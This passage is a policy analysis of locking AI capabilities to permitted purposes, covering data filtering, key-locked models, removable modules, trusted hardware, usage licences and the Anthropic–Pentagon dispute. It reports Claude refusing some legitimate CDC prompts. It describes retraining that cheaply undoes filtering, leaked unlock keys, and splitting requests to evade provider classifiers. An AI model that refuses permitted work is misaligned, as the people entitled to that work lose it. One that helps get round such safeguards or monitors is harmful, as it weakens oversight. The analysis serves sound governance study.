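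Storing the retained data in the customer's own cloud environment reduces the number of companies holding the text, but a thief or a court could still obtain the copy. Customers who use the models through Amazon's or Google's cloud services already store it this way. Popular AI (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic plans to offer this option to business customers more widely.

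OpenAI faces the same conflict. VPN Central's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations* reports that even approved customers may face extra restrictions on OpenAI's security models if they use zero data retention, because the company then can't see how they use the models. Customers who want the most dangerous capabilities therefore have to give up some confidentiality, which seems fair for a security company testing its own products.

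The hospital's easier option is to use a less capable model, keep zero retention and monitor its own staff. Anthropic applies the retention rule only to its most capable models, and drafting discharge summaries probably doesn't require one. The hospital already holds the patients' records, so storing the prompts reveals little that it doesn't know, and it can compare them with staff rotas and appointment lists that the provider never sees. The provider would have to trust the hospital to report its own breaches, which is reasonable if the worry is a single dishonest employee, but not if management has decided to sell insurance estimates.

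## Can a capability be locked to a permitted use?

A provider that publishes its model's weights gives up its controls at the interface, because a user such as a hospital can then run the model on its own machines. Any technical restriction then has to be in the model or in the hardware that runs it. A developer can leave a capability out of the model, make it depend on a credential, or encrypt the weights so that they run only on approved machines.

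### Removing a capability

So far, the most reliable way to remove a capability is to remove the text that teaches it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on weapons-related biology, using relatively harmless questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. They compiled a blocklist of technical terms and discarded every training document that contained two or more of them, about 8% of the main training set. In a milder version, they used a classifier to keep some of the harmless documents that the blocklist would have removed from the last phase of training. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) from scratch on the remaining text.

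The filtered models knew far less about the removed subject, and their other abilities showed no measurable loss. To test how well the filtering held up, O'Brien and colleagues trained the models further on up to 305 million tokens of text about the removed subject. They withstood more than ten times as much of this retraining as models with safeguards added after the main training. This is probably because those safeguards mostly suppress knowledge that is still in the weights, whereas a filtered model has to learn the subject for the first time.

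Two later studies used medicine as the subject to remove, so their results are easy to apply to the hospital. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual medical words and phrases from the training data and kept the rest of each document. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, the equivalent figure was about 1/30. The model trained without medical words and phrases scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in other subjects, including biology.

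This is impressive, but it would be useless as a purpose restriction for the hospital, because a model without medical knowledge is as bad at drafting a discharge summary as it is at estimating a patient's future claims.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to make medical knowledge harder to restore after filtering. They removed medical documents from the ordinary training data, then used some of them as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one that made the model worse at predicting medical text. The table shows how much medical text their largest model, with about a billion parameters, then had to train on to predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered model.

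| Method | Medical text needed (tokens) |
|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.10 million |
| Filtering, then suppressing medicine after training | 0.15 million |
| Filtering individual words and phrases | 0.23 million |
| Filtering, with suppression during training | 2.09 million |

Suppression during training multiplied the retraining needed by about 20, but it also left the model somewhat worse at biology than filtering alone did. Even so, 2.09 million tokens is only about 17 books' worth of text, or about 0.01% of the training data. The table somewhat understates the protection, because the model's answers to medical questions took longer to recover than its predictions of medical articles.

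Undoing data filtering also costs little money. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein sequences. Restoring the lost performance of their largest model cost between $47 and $79 in computer time. They also estimate that undoing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 for someone who already had suitable data and the skill to use it.

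That proviso matters more for some subjects than for others. O'Brien and colleagues expect data to be the main obstacle, and note that the dataset and test questions they used cost over $200,000 to make. Data on weapons is scarce and requires experts to assemble, but anyone can download medical articles. Filtering therefore works much better for rare and dangerous subjects than for ordinary professional ones.

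A filtered model can also use information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models passages containing the answers to questions about the removed subject, and the models did well. If a provider removed everything about insurance pricing from its training data, an underwriter could still paste in the company's own pricing rules along with the discharge summary, and the model would need little more than reading and arithmetic.

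O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply with harmful requests. Using a summary to set a premium fits neither category well. The skills involved are common, and the model learns them from documents that have nothing to do with insurance.

### A key in the prompt

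A developer who wants some users to have a capability could instead train the model to recognise those users. *SudoLM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a licensed clinician who needs prescription-drug information that a model withholds from the public. The method uses a key of ten random tokens, which the clinician's software places in the system prompt.

The training data pairs each medical question with a detailed answer and a refusal. When the key is present, the model learns to prefer the answer, and when it is absent, the refusal. For a question x with the key k, training minimises

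−log σ( β log [f(y₊ | k, x) / f₀(y₊ | k, x)] − β log [f(y₋ | k, x) / f₀(y₋ | k, x)] )

Here y₊ is the preferred response and y₋ the other, f is the probability the model now gives a response, and f₀ is the probability it gave before this training. The function σ converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the training pushes. The loss falls as the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the other.

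With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, access control was correct for 99.8% of the test questions. The model's score on MMLU, a general test covering 57 subjects, fell only from 65.2% to 63.9%. The medical answers that the key unlocked were about as good as those of a model trained on the same material without a lock.

The medical knowledge stays in the model's weights whether or not the user has the key. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their system has one fixed key and two levels of access, and that a leaked key could allow misuse. In a hospital, all the doctors would share one key, and there would be no easy way to cancel it when one of them left.

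The lock also works much less well when there are several permissions. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) retested it in *Chain-of-Authorization* with separate permissions for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. When users held a permission for the wrong subject, SudoLM failed to withhold the answer in 79% to 100% of cases, depending on the underlying model. In another test that gave each MMLU subject its own permission, a Llama model using SudoLM answered 14% of questions correctly for users who were entitled to the answers, compared with 69% for ordinary training on the same material.

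The comparison is somewhat harsh on SudoLM, which was designed for only two levels of access, and Li and colleagues were promoting their own alternative. Their model first writes down which permission the question requires, which ones the user has, and whether they match. It refused nearly all unauthorised requests and answered with 63% accuracy for authorised users on the same MMLU test.

### Removable parts

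A stronger design puts the restricted knowledge in a part of the model that the provider can switch off. In *Permissioned LLMs*, Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025) do this with adapters, small sets of extra weights added to a finished model. They train one adapter on each restricted collection of data. When a user logs in, the system activates only the adapters for data the user may see.

The paper's example is a clinic where doctors, nurses and administrative staff need different information. If the billing office has no access to psychiatric notes, the model answers the office's questions without using any weights trained on those notes. This is a firmer guarantee than a trained refusal because the weights in use don't contain the knowledge in the notes.

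Providing access to several collections at once is harder. Running more than two separate adapters together caused severe interference. Merging the adapters in advance worked better, but quality still fell as their number grew. Training a new adapter for each combination gave the best results, but ten collections could require up to 1,023 adapters. Jayaraman and colleagues expect real organisations to need far fewer, which seems right for a clinic with only a few job types.

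*AC-LoRA* describes a corporate chatbot that also keeps separate adapters for restricted datasets and chooses among them based on the question and the user's permissions. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that separate parameters for each role split up knowledge the roles should share, and become harder to maintain as the number of roles grows.

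Building the parts in from the start avoids some of these problems. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, present a method called GRAM. It extends gradient routing, a technique that uses the label on each piece of training text to decide which parameters the text may change. GRAM works as follows:

1. Each layer of the model has a large core and several small modules, one for each restricted subject.
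2. When the model trains on virology papers, both the core and the virology module process the text. Training always changes the module, but in the main experiment it changed the core only half the time, so that specialist knowledge collected in the module.
3. When the model trains on ordinary text, training changes the core. Sometimes it also switches on a random module, so that the core learns to work with or without it.
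4. To serve a user who may not have virology, the provider switches off that module.

For an input h, a layer with four modules computes

output = core(h) + m₁ × module₁(h) + … + m₄ × module₄(h)

where each m is 1 if the user has permission for that subject and 0 otherwise. Four modules therefore allow 16 versions of the model after a single training run.

Roland and colleagues trained an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. It performed about as well as five separately filtered models, using a fifth of the computation. In further tests with models of up to 5 billion parameters, larger models kept less knowledge of the removed subject.

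Some ability remains when a module is off. In a smaller experiment on children's stories, the researchers scored performance as the fraction of ordinary training a model would need to reach the same level. Topics whose modules were on scored 0.95 on average and the core scored 0.94, so the method slightly reduced general performance. One topic still scored 0.61 after it was removed. A separate model trained with that topic filtered out scored 0.65 on it, so most of the remaining ability was probably general skill in predicting stories, which no module could have contained.

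GRAM's clearest advantage came when half of the training data had no labels. Scores on the removed subjects were then 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering, where lower is better. Once a module starts to specialise, it appears to absorb much of the related unlabelled text. This would matter in practice because developers could never label every document correctly.

FlexOlmo, a 2025 project led by the Allen Institute for AI, applies a similar idea to datasets. Each data owner trains a module on its own machines and contributes the module without sharing the data. If an owner withdraws permission, the combined model's operator can leave out that owner's module, which is much easier than removing one dataset's influence from an ordinary model. The owner still depends on the operator to respect the withdrawal.

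Roland and colleagues warn that no method may be able to cleanly separate a restricted skill from a permitted one that overlaps heavily with it. They also don't know how well the separation survives the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. The overlap is the greater concern for purpose restrictions. For example, planning a heart patient's care for the next five years and estimating the cost of that care require nearly the same knowledge, so it is unclear which text should train the "care" module and which should train the "pricing" module.

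### Weights that run only on approved machines

A provider can also keep control of the weights after sending them to a customer. It does this with trusted execution environments, the protected hardware that Birrell and colleagues used to control access to sensitive data. A hospital could receive a model in this way:

1. The provider encrypts the weights and sends them to the hospital.
2. The hospital's machine loads the approved software in its protected area. The hardware then signs a fingerprint of that software, a step called remote attestation.
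3. The provider checks the signature and releases the decryption key only to that protected area.
4. Doctors use the model normally, but the hospital can't copy the weights or run them with different software.

The patient's record never has to leave the hospital, which is an advantage over a hosted service. The provider also keeps more control than if it published the weights, because it could require the approved software to include a filter or a limit on requests.

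Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, report that some versions of the necessary security features are already common in AI chips because they also protect against ordinary cyberattacks. Support for large models was less complete in April 2025, when Petrie, Aarne and colleagues wrote in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that the protection did not yet cover work spread across several AI chips, although Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would support this.

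Petrie and colleagues go further with a proposed design called flexHEG. Each AI chip would share a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, which would inspect everything entering and leaving the chip. If someone opened the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the chip. The second processor could also block the chip unless it received regular updates, for example every three months. Either the chip's owner or a group of governments could set the rules.

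The table sets out the rules that such hardware could check.

| Rule | What the hardware would check | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Only approved software may use the weights | A fingerprint of the software | Available on some chips |
| The model may run only on approved machines | The identity of each machine | Partly available, stronger version proposed |
| The model may run only in certain countries | The chip's approximate location | Proposed |
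| Large computations need a current licence | The licence and its expiry date | Proposed |
| Training must stay below a set size | The number of operations | Proposed |
| The model must run with certain safeguards | The software around the model | Partly available, stronger version proposed |
| The output may be used only for patient care | Nothing the hardware can observe | No known method |

Baker and colleagues caution that many of the proposed technologies have yet to be built or seriously tested. They also point out that verifying compliance with a technical rule doesn't show that the rule serves its policy aim. For example, a government may confirm that a company trained a model with fewer than a set number of operations and still not know whether the model is safe.

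Most of these proposals concern very large systems. Baker and colleagues consider the use of thousands of chips for several months, because they aim to verify treaties between states. A hospital server with a few chips would fall well outside such a scheme.

### One skill, two purposes

All of these methods lock a subject, a person or a place of execution. In simplified form, the lock computes

allowed = D(subject, person, place)

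Purpose isn't one of the lock's three inputs, so if two requests match on all three, the lock must treat them alike, even if only one is for a permitted purpose.

Computer security is the clearest example. Suppose a security engineer asks a model to find flaws in the software that controls a hospital's infusion pumps. The model reads the code, finds a place where an unusually long message would overwrite part of the pump's memory, and reports the line number. The engineer uses the report to write a fix, but a criminal could use the same report to threaten the hospital. Both uses depend on the same skill of noticing the flaw. Roland and colleagues describe cybersecurity knowledge as something people can use to strengthen systems or to attack them.

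A developer might try a narrower restriction, keeping the model's ability to find flaws but removing its ability to write attacks. This would help a little, because the criminal would have to do more of the work. But it would also make defenders' work harder, because they write demonstration attacks to show a sceptical manager that a flaw is serious or to check that a fix works. And the criminal could still learn where to look from the model's report of a flaw.

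### Person and place as proxies

Defenders of capability locks can reply that people in certain jobs and institutions mostly use a capability for the same things, so a lock based on a user's job or institution will usually be right without identifying the purpose of each use. Roland and colleagues propose limiting dangerous capabilities to trusted deployments with a legitimate need, and providers of hosted models already use identity checks on the same principle.

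This example uses invented numbers to show how much vetting could achieve. Suppose 100,000 people want a model that finds software flaws. Of these, 1,000 intend to attack someone and the other 99,000 are defenders. A vetting process admits 60% of the defenders and 2% of the attackers.

| Group | Want access | Get access |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders | 99,000 | 59,400 |
| Attackers | 1,000 | 20 |

Vetting cuts the share of users who are attackers from 1% to about 0.03%. For a capability that could cause great harm, this may well justify excluding the 39,600 defenders who fail the vetting. It is a good argument for locking the virology module to accredited laboratories, where supervisors can also see what staff do with it.

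The proxy works because attackers and defenders in this example are mostly different people in different places. It fails to the extent that the same people in the same place pursue both purposes. Anyone with enough skill and resources may also get around the lock, so the real figures would be less favourable.

The proxy would work fairly well for the company that runs clinics and sells health insurance. The company could install the clinical model on protected machines in its clinics and give only clinical staff the credential. A pricing analyst at head office would then have neither the machine nor the credential, but a member of the clinical staff who wanted to help the pricing team would have both. The lock would limit the people able to misuse the assistant to the clinical staff, and the company would still have to supervise them.

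A separate database could achieve much the same with less effort. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could leave dual-use knowledge out of a hosted model and let the model look it up only when serving trusted users. The provider could then withdraw a user's access without retraining the model. A hospital's records system already works like this. A model used there gets a patient's diagnosis from the record in its prompt, so controlling who can open the record protects the patient more directly than any change to the model's weights.

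The proxy fails for the discharge summary. The hospital could use a model with a medical module that only doctors can activate, on a machine with hardware-verified approved software. A doctor would produce the summary in the approved place for the declared purpose, and every check would correctly pass. Once the hospital sent the summary to the insurer, none of these locks would apply, because an underwriter can read it without an AI model.

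## Do contracts and licences bind users where software cannot?

A contract can restrict what people do with a text after they have read it, which no technical control on a model can do. If an insurer has promised a hospital to use discharge summaries only for billing, it breaks that promise when an underwriter raises a patient's premium because of something in a summary, even if the underwriter copies none of the text. But a contract binds only those who agreed to it, and enforcing it requires one of them to discover the breach, prove it and think it worth pursuing.

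### Usage policies and behavioural licences

A provider that hosts its own model restricts customers through a usage policy, which lists forbidden uses and uses allowed only under certain conditions. Customers accept the policy along with the terms of service. A hospital, for example, then has to make its staff follow the policy. If the hospital buys access through a cloud company, that company has to pass the policy on to the hospital.

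For a model with public weights, the equivalent is a behavioural licence, which lets anyone download and run the model as long as they avoid certain uses. The best known are the Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL). Anyone who shares a RAIL-licensed model, or a modified version of it, must attach the same restrictions.

*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) reports that all the major developers of generative AI have terms restricting how people may use their models. These terms commonly ban illegal activity, abuse, violations of privacy, impersonation, election misinformation and unsupervised professional advice. Many also forbid customers from training competing models on the outputs.

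Some of these terms would suit the hospital well. In 2024, Anthropic's policy required a qualified professional to review any advice that directly affected people in fields such as healthcare. The hospital complies if a doctor signs every summary, and an auditor can check the signatures. Other terms are too broad. The RAIL licence for Stable Diffusion, an image generator, bans using the model "to provide medical advice and medical results interpretation". If a language model's licence had the same clause, a hospital that used the model for discharge summaries would arguably be in breach, because a summary explains test results. Many open models have no such clauses. Qwen3, which the European university hospital installed on its own network, comes with an ordinary open-source licence that doesn't restrict purposes.

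### The record of enforcement

Providers have mostly enforced their terms by closing accounts. In January 2024, OpenAI banned a developer who had built a chatbot imitating the US presidential candidate Dean Phillips for a political group that supported him. The breach was easy to find because the bot was meant to talk to voters. Later that year, OpenAI threatened to ban users who tried to make a model reveal its hidden reasoning.

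Developers of open models can't close a user's account, and they have been less successful at enforcing their terms. Meta sent copyright takedown notices to websites that hosted unofficial copies of its first Llama model, but gave up as the copies spread and recipients contested the notices. Nearly all licences for open image generators prohibit making intimate images of people without their consent, but people made them anyway and no developer sued. The San Francisco City Attorney sued the operators of some websites that offered such images, but under California law rather than the licences.

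In December 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued for damages or an injunction over a breach of its responsible-use terms. They also found that models answered medical, financial and legal questions that the terms seemed to prohibit. Those answers may still comply, because the terms usually allow such advice if a professional reviews it, and the model can't verify whether one will.

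Terms that nobody enforces can still deter careful researchers, who read them and worry about them, but people making abusive images probably never read them. The image-generator company Midjourney once warned users that if they knowingly infringed someone's copyright and this cost the company money, it would "come find" them and collect it. Researchers testing whether image models reproduced copyrighted pictures objected, and Midjourney removed the warning.

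### Why weak copyright matters

Henderson and Lemley doubt that many of these terms would survive in court. Their argument starts from how software licences normally work. Copyright binds everyone, because nobody may copy a protected work without permission. A developer can therefore grant permission on conditions and sue anyone who copies the work without meeting them. This includes people who never saw the licence, since they have no permission at all.

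This depends on the developer owning a copyright, and AI developers probably don't own one in their models' outputs. US copyright law requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), and the Copyright Office's 2023 guidance suggests that developers are unlikely to qualify as authors when their models generate the text. Most providers also give up whatever rights they might have. OpenAI assigns them to the user, and Google claims none in text from its Gemma models. Anthropic's 2024 terms made the transfer conditional on the user's compliance, but a user who broke the terms would lose nothing under that condition if Anthropic had no copyright to transfer.

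Model weights may be no easier to protect. They are a poor fit for copyright because an automated process creates them and they work more like a procedure than a piece of writing. A developer could argue that the weights are a kind of database of its training data, but developers mostly trained on other people's material, and they tend to argue in court that their models rarely store copies of it.

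Without copyright, a provider has to rely mainly on contract. Unlike some restrictions on land, which bind every later owner, contractual restrictions on AI outputs bind only the customers who agree to them. If a customer posts a model's answers online and a competitor trains on them, the provider has no contract with the competitor to enforce.

Courts may refuse to enforce a use restriction even against a user who agreed to it. In the United States, federal copyright law can override state contract law, and some courts refuse to enforce a promise not to copy something that copyright law allows people to copy. Other courts are more willing to enforce such promises, so the result depends on where the provider sues. Terms that forbid competing with the provider are easier to challenge, because they can also conflict with antitrust law. Henderson and Lemley expect laws against hacking and breaking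 digital locks to give providers little help.

The table applies this to the discharge summary. The data broker, who buys the text from the insurer, is an addition to the example.

| Person | What they agreed to | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital | The provider's usage policy | The provider |
| A hospital employee | The hospital's staff rules | The hospital |
| The insurer | Its contract with the hospital, if there is one | The hospital |
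| A data broker | At most, a contract with the insurer | The insurer |

The provider's policy therefore binds no one beyond the hospital. The hospital can extend a restriction to the insurer by writing it into their contract, which is the most useful contract in the example. But if the insurer gets the summary from the patient instead, it has made no promise to the hospital about that copy.

Stronger copyright would be of limited help in enforcing purpose restrictions. Suppose the doctor rewrites enough of a summary to own a copyright in her wording. The underwriter can still lawfully read it and raise the premium, because copyright restricts copying, not reading. US courts also distinguish conditions on a copyright licence, which support a copyright claim, from side promises, which support only a contract claim. To count as a condition, a restriction needs some connection to the rights that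 copyright grants. A ban on training a competing model has that connection because training involves copying, but a ban on use in insurance pricing has almost none.

### What contracts can still do

These doubts matter least when the customer has signed a contract with the provider. A hospital that negotiated its contract can hardly claim it never agreed to the terms, and a provider that hosts the model can end the service without proving that it owns anything. The copyright objection is also weaker against a restriction that covers only purpose. A promise not to use a summary to price insurance restricts a business practice but leaves the text free to copy, so it doesn't recreate copyright. This argument seems sound, though a court might disagree.

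A legislature can also strengthen a contract by backing it with a statutory duty. California's AI Transparency Act requires providers to put hidden markers in generated content and to bind licensees by contract to keep the system able to do so. A provider that learns a licensee has removed this ability must revoke the licence within 96 hours. Henderson and Lemley cite the Act as an example of lawmakers trusting licences too much, but it also orders the licensee to stop using the system once the licence is revoked. This duty comes from the statute, so it applies whether or not anyone owns a copyright in the model.

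Damages are a harder problem. Courts usually compensate a claimant only for its own loss. Suppose the insurer uses summaries to charge 200 patients £300 more each. The patients lose £60,000 between them, but the AI provider loses nothing it could measure. Even if it had a contract with the insurer, it would have little to claim and little reason to pay lawyers. The hospital could set a sum payable for each breach in its contract, though courts may refuse to enforce an excessive one.

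The hospital would probably gain more from a right to inspect the insurer's pricing files and methods. An audit like the one Tschantz, Datta and Wing designed requires that access. The insurer might refuse to sign, and a hospital that needs the insurer to pay its bills may not be able to insist.

### The Pentagon's use of Claude

Bargaining power also decided the best-documented dispute over a usage policy so far, between Anthropic and the US Department of War (the administration's current name for the Department of Defense). The court records describe what a provider could and couldn't enforce when its customer ran the model.

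US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025, the Department used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through Anthropic's partner platforms. The partners agreed to a usage policy with fewer restrictions than the commercial one. It permitted analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets by itself.

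The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (August 27, 2026) shows that the policy was a purely contractual limit. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and couldn't directly see how the Department used the model. Claude Gov did have a monitor that recorded a risk score for each prompt, but the monitor couldn't block anything, and Anthropic had no access to the scores, which might have pointed to a breach.

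Anthropic also can't alter a Claude model or shut it down after deployment, and the model doesn't change. To update it, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Department and its cloud providers test before use. MLex's *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude* reports that Anthropic told the appeals court the same.

In autumn 2025, the two sides began discussing a new deployment. The Department asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise, he said, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump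 told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company.

The Department could have broken the two limits without Anthropic seeing it, yet it spent months trying to have them removed. This is good evidence that a contract can influence a user's behaviour even when no software enforces it. Contractors and government lawyers also read contracts, and an official who orders a forbidden use has to rely on all of them to stay quiet. The dispute doesn't show that the Department would have obeyed the limits in an emergency, because neither lawsuit was about whether it had ever broken them.

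One incident shows how unclear such limits can become. During a military operation, an Anthropic executive said something to one of the Department's software suppliers that the Department took as questioning the use of Claude. The Northern District of California found nothing in the record to show whether the concern was about reliability, legality or something else. Anthropic took no known action to stop the use, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Department that the company had no objection. The Department still cited the episode as a reason to distrust the company.

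### Refusals travel with the model

The two courts that heard the dispute appear to disagree about whether Anthropic could control what Claude did for the government, but their statements can both be true because they concern different restrictions. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) states that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and that these had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users more than once. The district court found that Anthropic couldn't enforce its policy by technical means.

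Training changes the weights, so every copy of the model carries a trained refusal. If Anthropic trains Claude not to help make biological weapons, a copy on a military network will also tend to refuse, even though Anthropic can't see the request. A usage policy is a separate document with no effect on the weights. The copy has no information about a promise by its user's employer not to conduct mass surveillance, and it will probably comply with a harmless-looking request to summarise some messages.

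The best-documented refusals occurred in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). According to an order from the federal court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model suitable for the agency's work, and nothing suggested that the CDC thought the limits were malicious or was unhappy with the solution. Commercial Claude also has safeguards outside the model's weights that can intervene in real time, and the order doesn't specify whether the model or these safeguards blocked the prompts.

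Like the London hospitals' filter, Anthropic's rule about content had blocked a proper use. Anthropic had no control that could stop the two military uses it had forbidden, even though this rule could keep a health agency from doing its job.

The Department's lawyers argued that Anthropic could secretly change a future model's behaviour before delivery to reflect the company's own moral views. This was the only route technically open to Anthropic, which trains each model before handing it over. But every supplier could do the same, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. The argument suggests that as providers get better at building purpose restrictions into their models, customers have more reason to worry about what else they have built in.

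### OpenAI's agreement

On the day the Department cut off Anthropic, it reached an agreement to use OpenAI's models on classified networks. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. The company criticises other developers for relying mainly on usage policies in national security work, a description that fits Claude Gov.

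| | Claude Gov | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Where the model runs | Systems of the Department and its partners | Cloud only |
| Safety software | A monitor that can't intervene | Classifiers that OpenAI runs and updates |
| What the provider can see | Neither prompts nor risk scores | At least what its classifiers report |
| Provider's staff | Respond to feedback and requests | Engineers and safety researchers with security clearance |
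| If the customer breaks the terms | The deployed model keeps working | OpenAI could end the service |

OpenAI claims this arrangement lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses the red lines. It has more control than Anthropic had, because it can update a classifier when it discovers a new kind of misuse, and its staff may learn things about a project that they couldn't learn from prompts. OpenAI doesn't say how much of the Department's work its staff see.

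However, many breaches would look like permitted work. Suppose an analyst gives the model 500 private messages and asks who knows whom. This is ordinary intelligence work if the writers are foreign soldiers, but it may be the surveillance that the agreement forbids if they are Americans, and the messages may not show anyone's nationality. The analyst could also submit the messages one at a time and assemble the network in another program. A request to identify the vehicle in a photograph is also identical whether an officer will check the answer or a program will use it to open fire.

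OpenAI argues that its models can't power fully autonomous weapons because those would need a model on the weapon itself, which it doesn't supply. Cloud hosting rules out some designs, such as a drone that has to choose targets after losing its radio link. But a weapon with a working connection could receive instructions from a program that consults a model in the cloud. OpenAI's statement that such use "cannot happen" is too strong, unless the company can also control what the Department connects to its service.

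The published contract also prohibits less than the red lines do. It permits "all lawful purposes", the wording that Anthropic had rejected. It forbids using the model to independently direct autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Where none of these requires human control, this clause doesn't prohibit the use. OpenAI replies that the contract fixes the law and policy as they stood at signing, but in the published wording only the directive on autonomous weapons carries a date.

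Within days, on March 2, OpenAI amended the surveillance clause to bar the Department from intentionally using its system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. Covering purchased data closed an important gap, because a great deal of revealing data is on sale. But the word "intentionally" makes the rule depend on what the user had in mind, which is hard for an outsider to check. The Department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, wouldn't use the service without a new agreement. OpenAI can enforce that limit much better, because it only has to know which agency holds the account.

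In an internal memo that The Information published, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" and much of the messaging about it "straight up lies". He ran a rival that had just lost the customer, so he was not a neutral judge, and "theater" understates the difference between running classifiers and having no view of how the model is used. OpenAI can probably detect careless or blatant breaches, but it hasn't shown that it could detect one that officials wanted to hide.

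If OpenAI found a breach, its stated remedy would be to terminate the contract. This would cut off the military's access to the model, but it would be politically difficult because the military had just threatened to force another supplier to keep serving it. Termination is therefore a less credible threat against the military than against a hospital.

### Two courts, two rulings

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9 because the Department had used two different laws. According to the company's appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026), one label rested on a statute about military systems and the other on a broader law about federal purchasing. Anthropic won the first case and lost the second.

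In the first, the Northern District of California ruled on August 27 that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and gone beyond the statute. Judge Lin accepted that the Department could choose any AI supplier, but said it couldn't impose sweeping penalties on a critic. She pointed out that the Department's negotiator had written "we are very close here" about a new contract on March 4, the day after the formal decision that Anthropic was a security risk.

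On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other label by two votes to one. Judge Katsas, joined by Judge Rao, found "ample support" for the Department's view that continued use of Claude posed a risk. He relied on the restrictions built into the model and on the dispute over the military operation, which had left the Department unsure whether Claude would work when needed. The majority also rejected the free-speech claim. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the passage in which Katsas notes that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without retaliation, and that the Department acted only when the company refused the contract term.

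Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who is not the Henderson of the *Mirage* article, dissented. She concluded that the statute didn't authorise the Department's action, so she didn't need to decide the free-speech claim. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, she had called Hegseth's decision a "spectacular overreach" at the May hearing but said she saw no evidence of malice.

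The wording of the two laws may explain part of the difference. The military statute defines a supply chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. The purchasing law refers to "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. A supplier with openly declared limits fits the second definition more easily, though both also mention sabotage and malicious functions, which nobody proved. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary where Congress's own words indicate what kind of threat it had in mind. The wording can't explain everything, because the two courts also read the same events differently, one as punishment for speech and the other as a failed negotiation.

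On October 13, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's argument that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, also complains that the ruling creates uncertainty for contractors. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because, since 2018, the court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

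Unless the full court intervenes, a provider that insists on a purpose restriction risks losing both the contract in question and business from the agency's contractors, because the purchasing law lets an agency bar its contractors from using that provider for the agency's work. A small AI company that depends on such contractors might decide that it couldn't risk imposing a restriction at all.

### Who should decide?

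The government argues that a private company shouldn't hold a veto over lawful military decisions. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier of essential technology keeping control over lawful uses, because commanders then can't be sure what will work. MeriTalk reports that the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, likewise argued that operational control belongs to the president and the Department. The D.C. Circuit's majority agreed that balancing the risks was up to them, as quoted in Stanciuc (2026), *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*.

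The worry has some basis. According to the Department's negotiator, Anthropic's leaders suggested in December 2025 that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits, and no commander would want to depend on that call. However, the district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond the usage policy.

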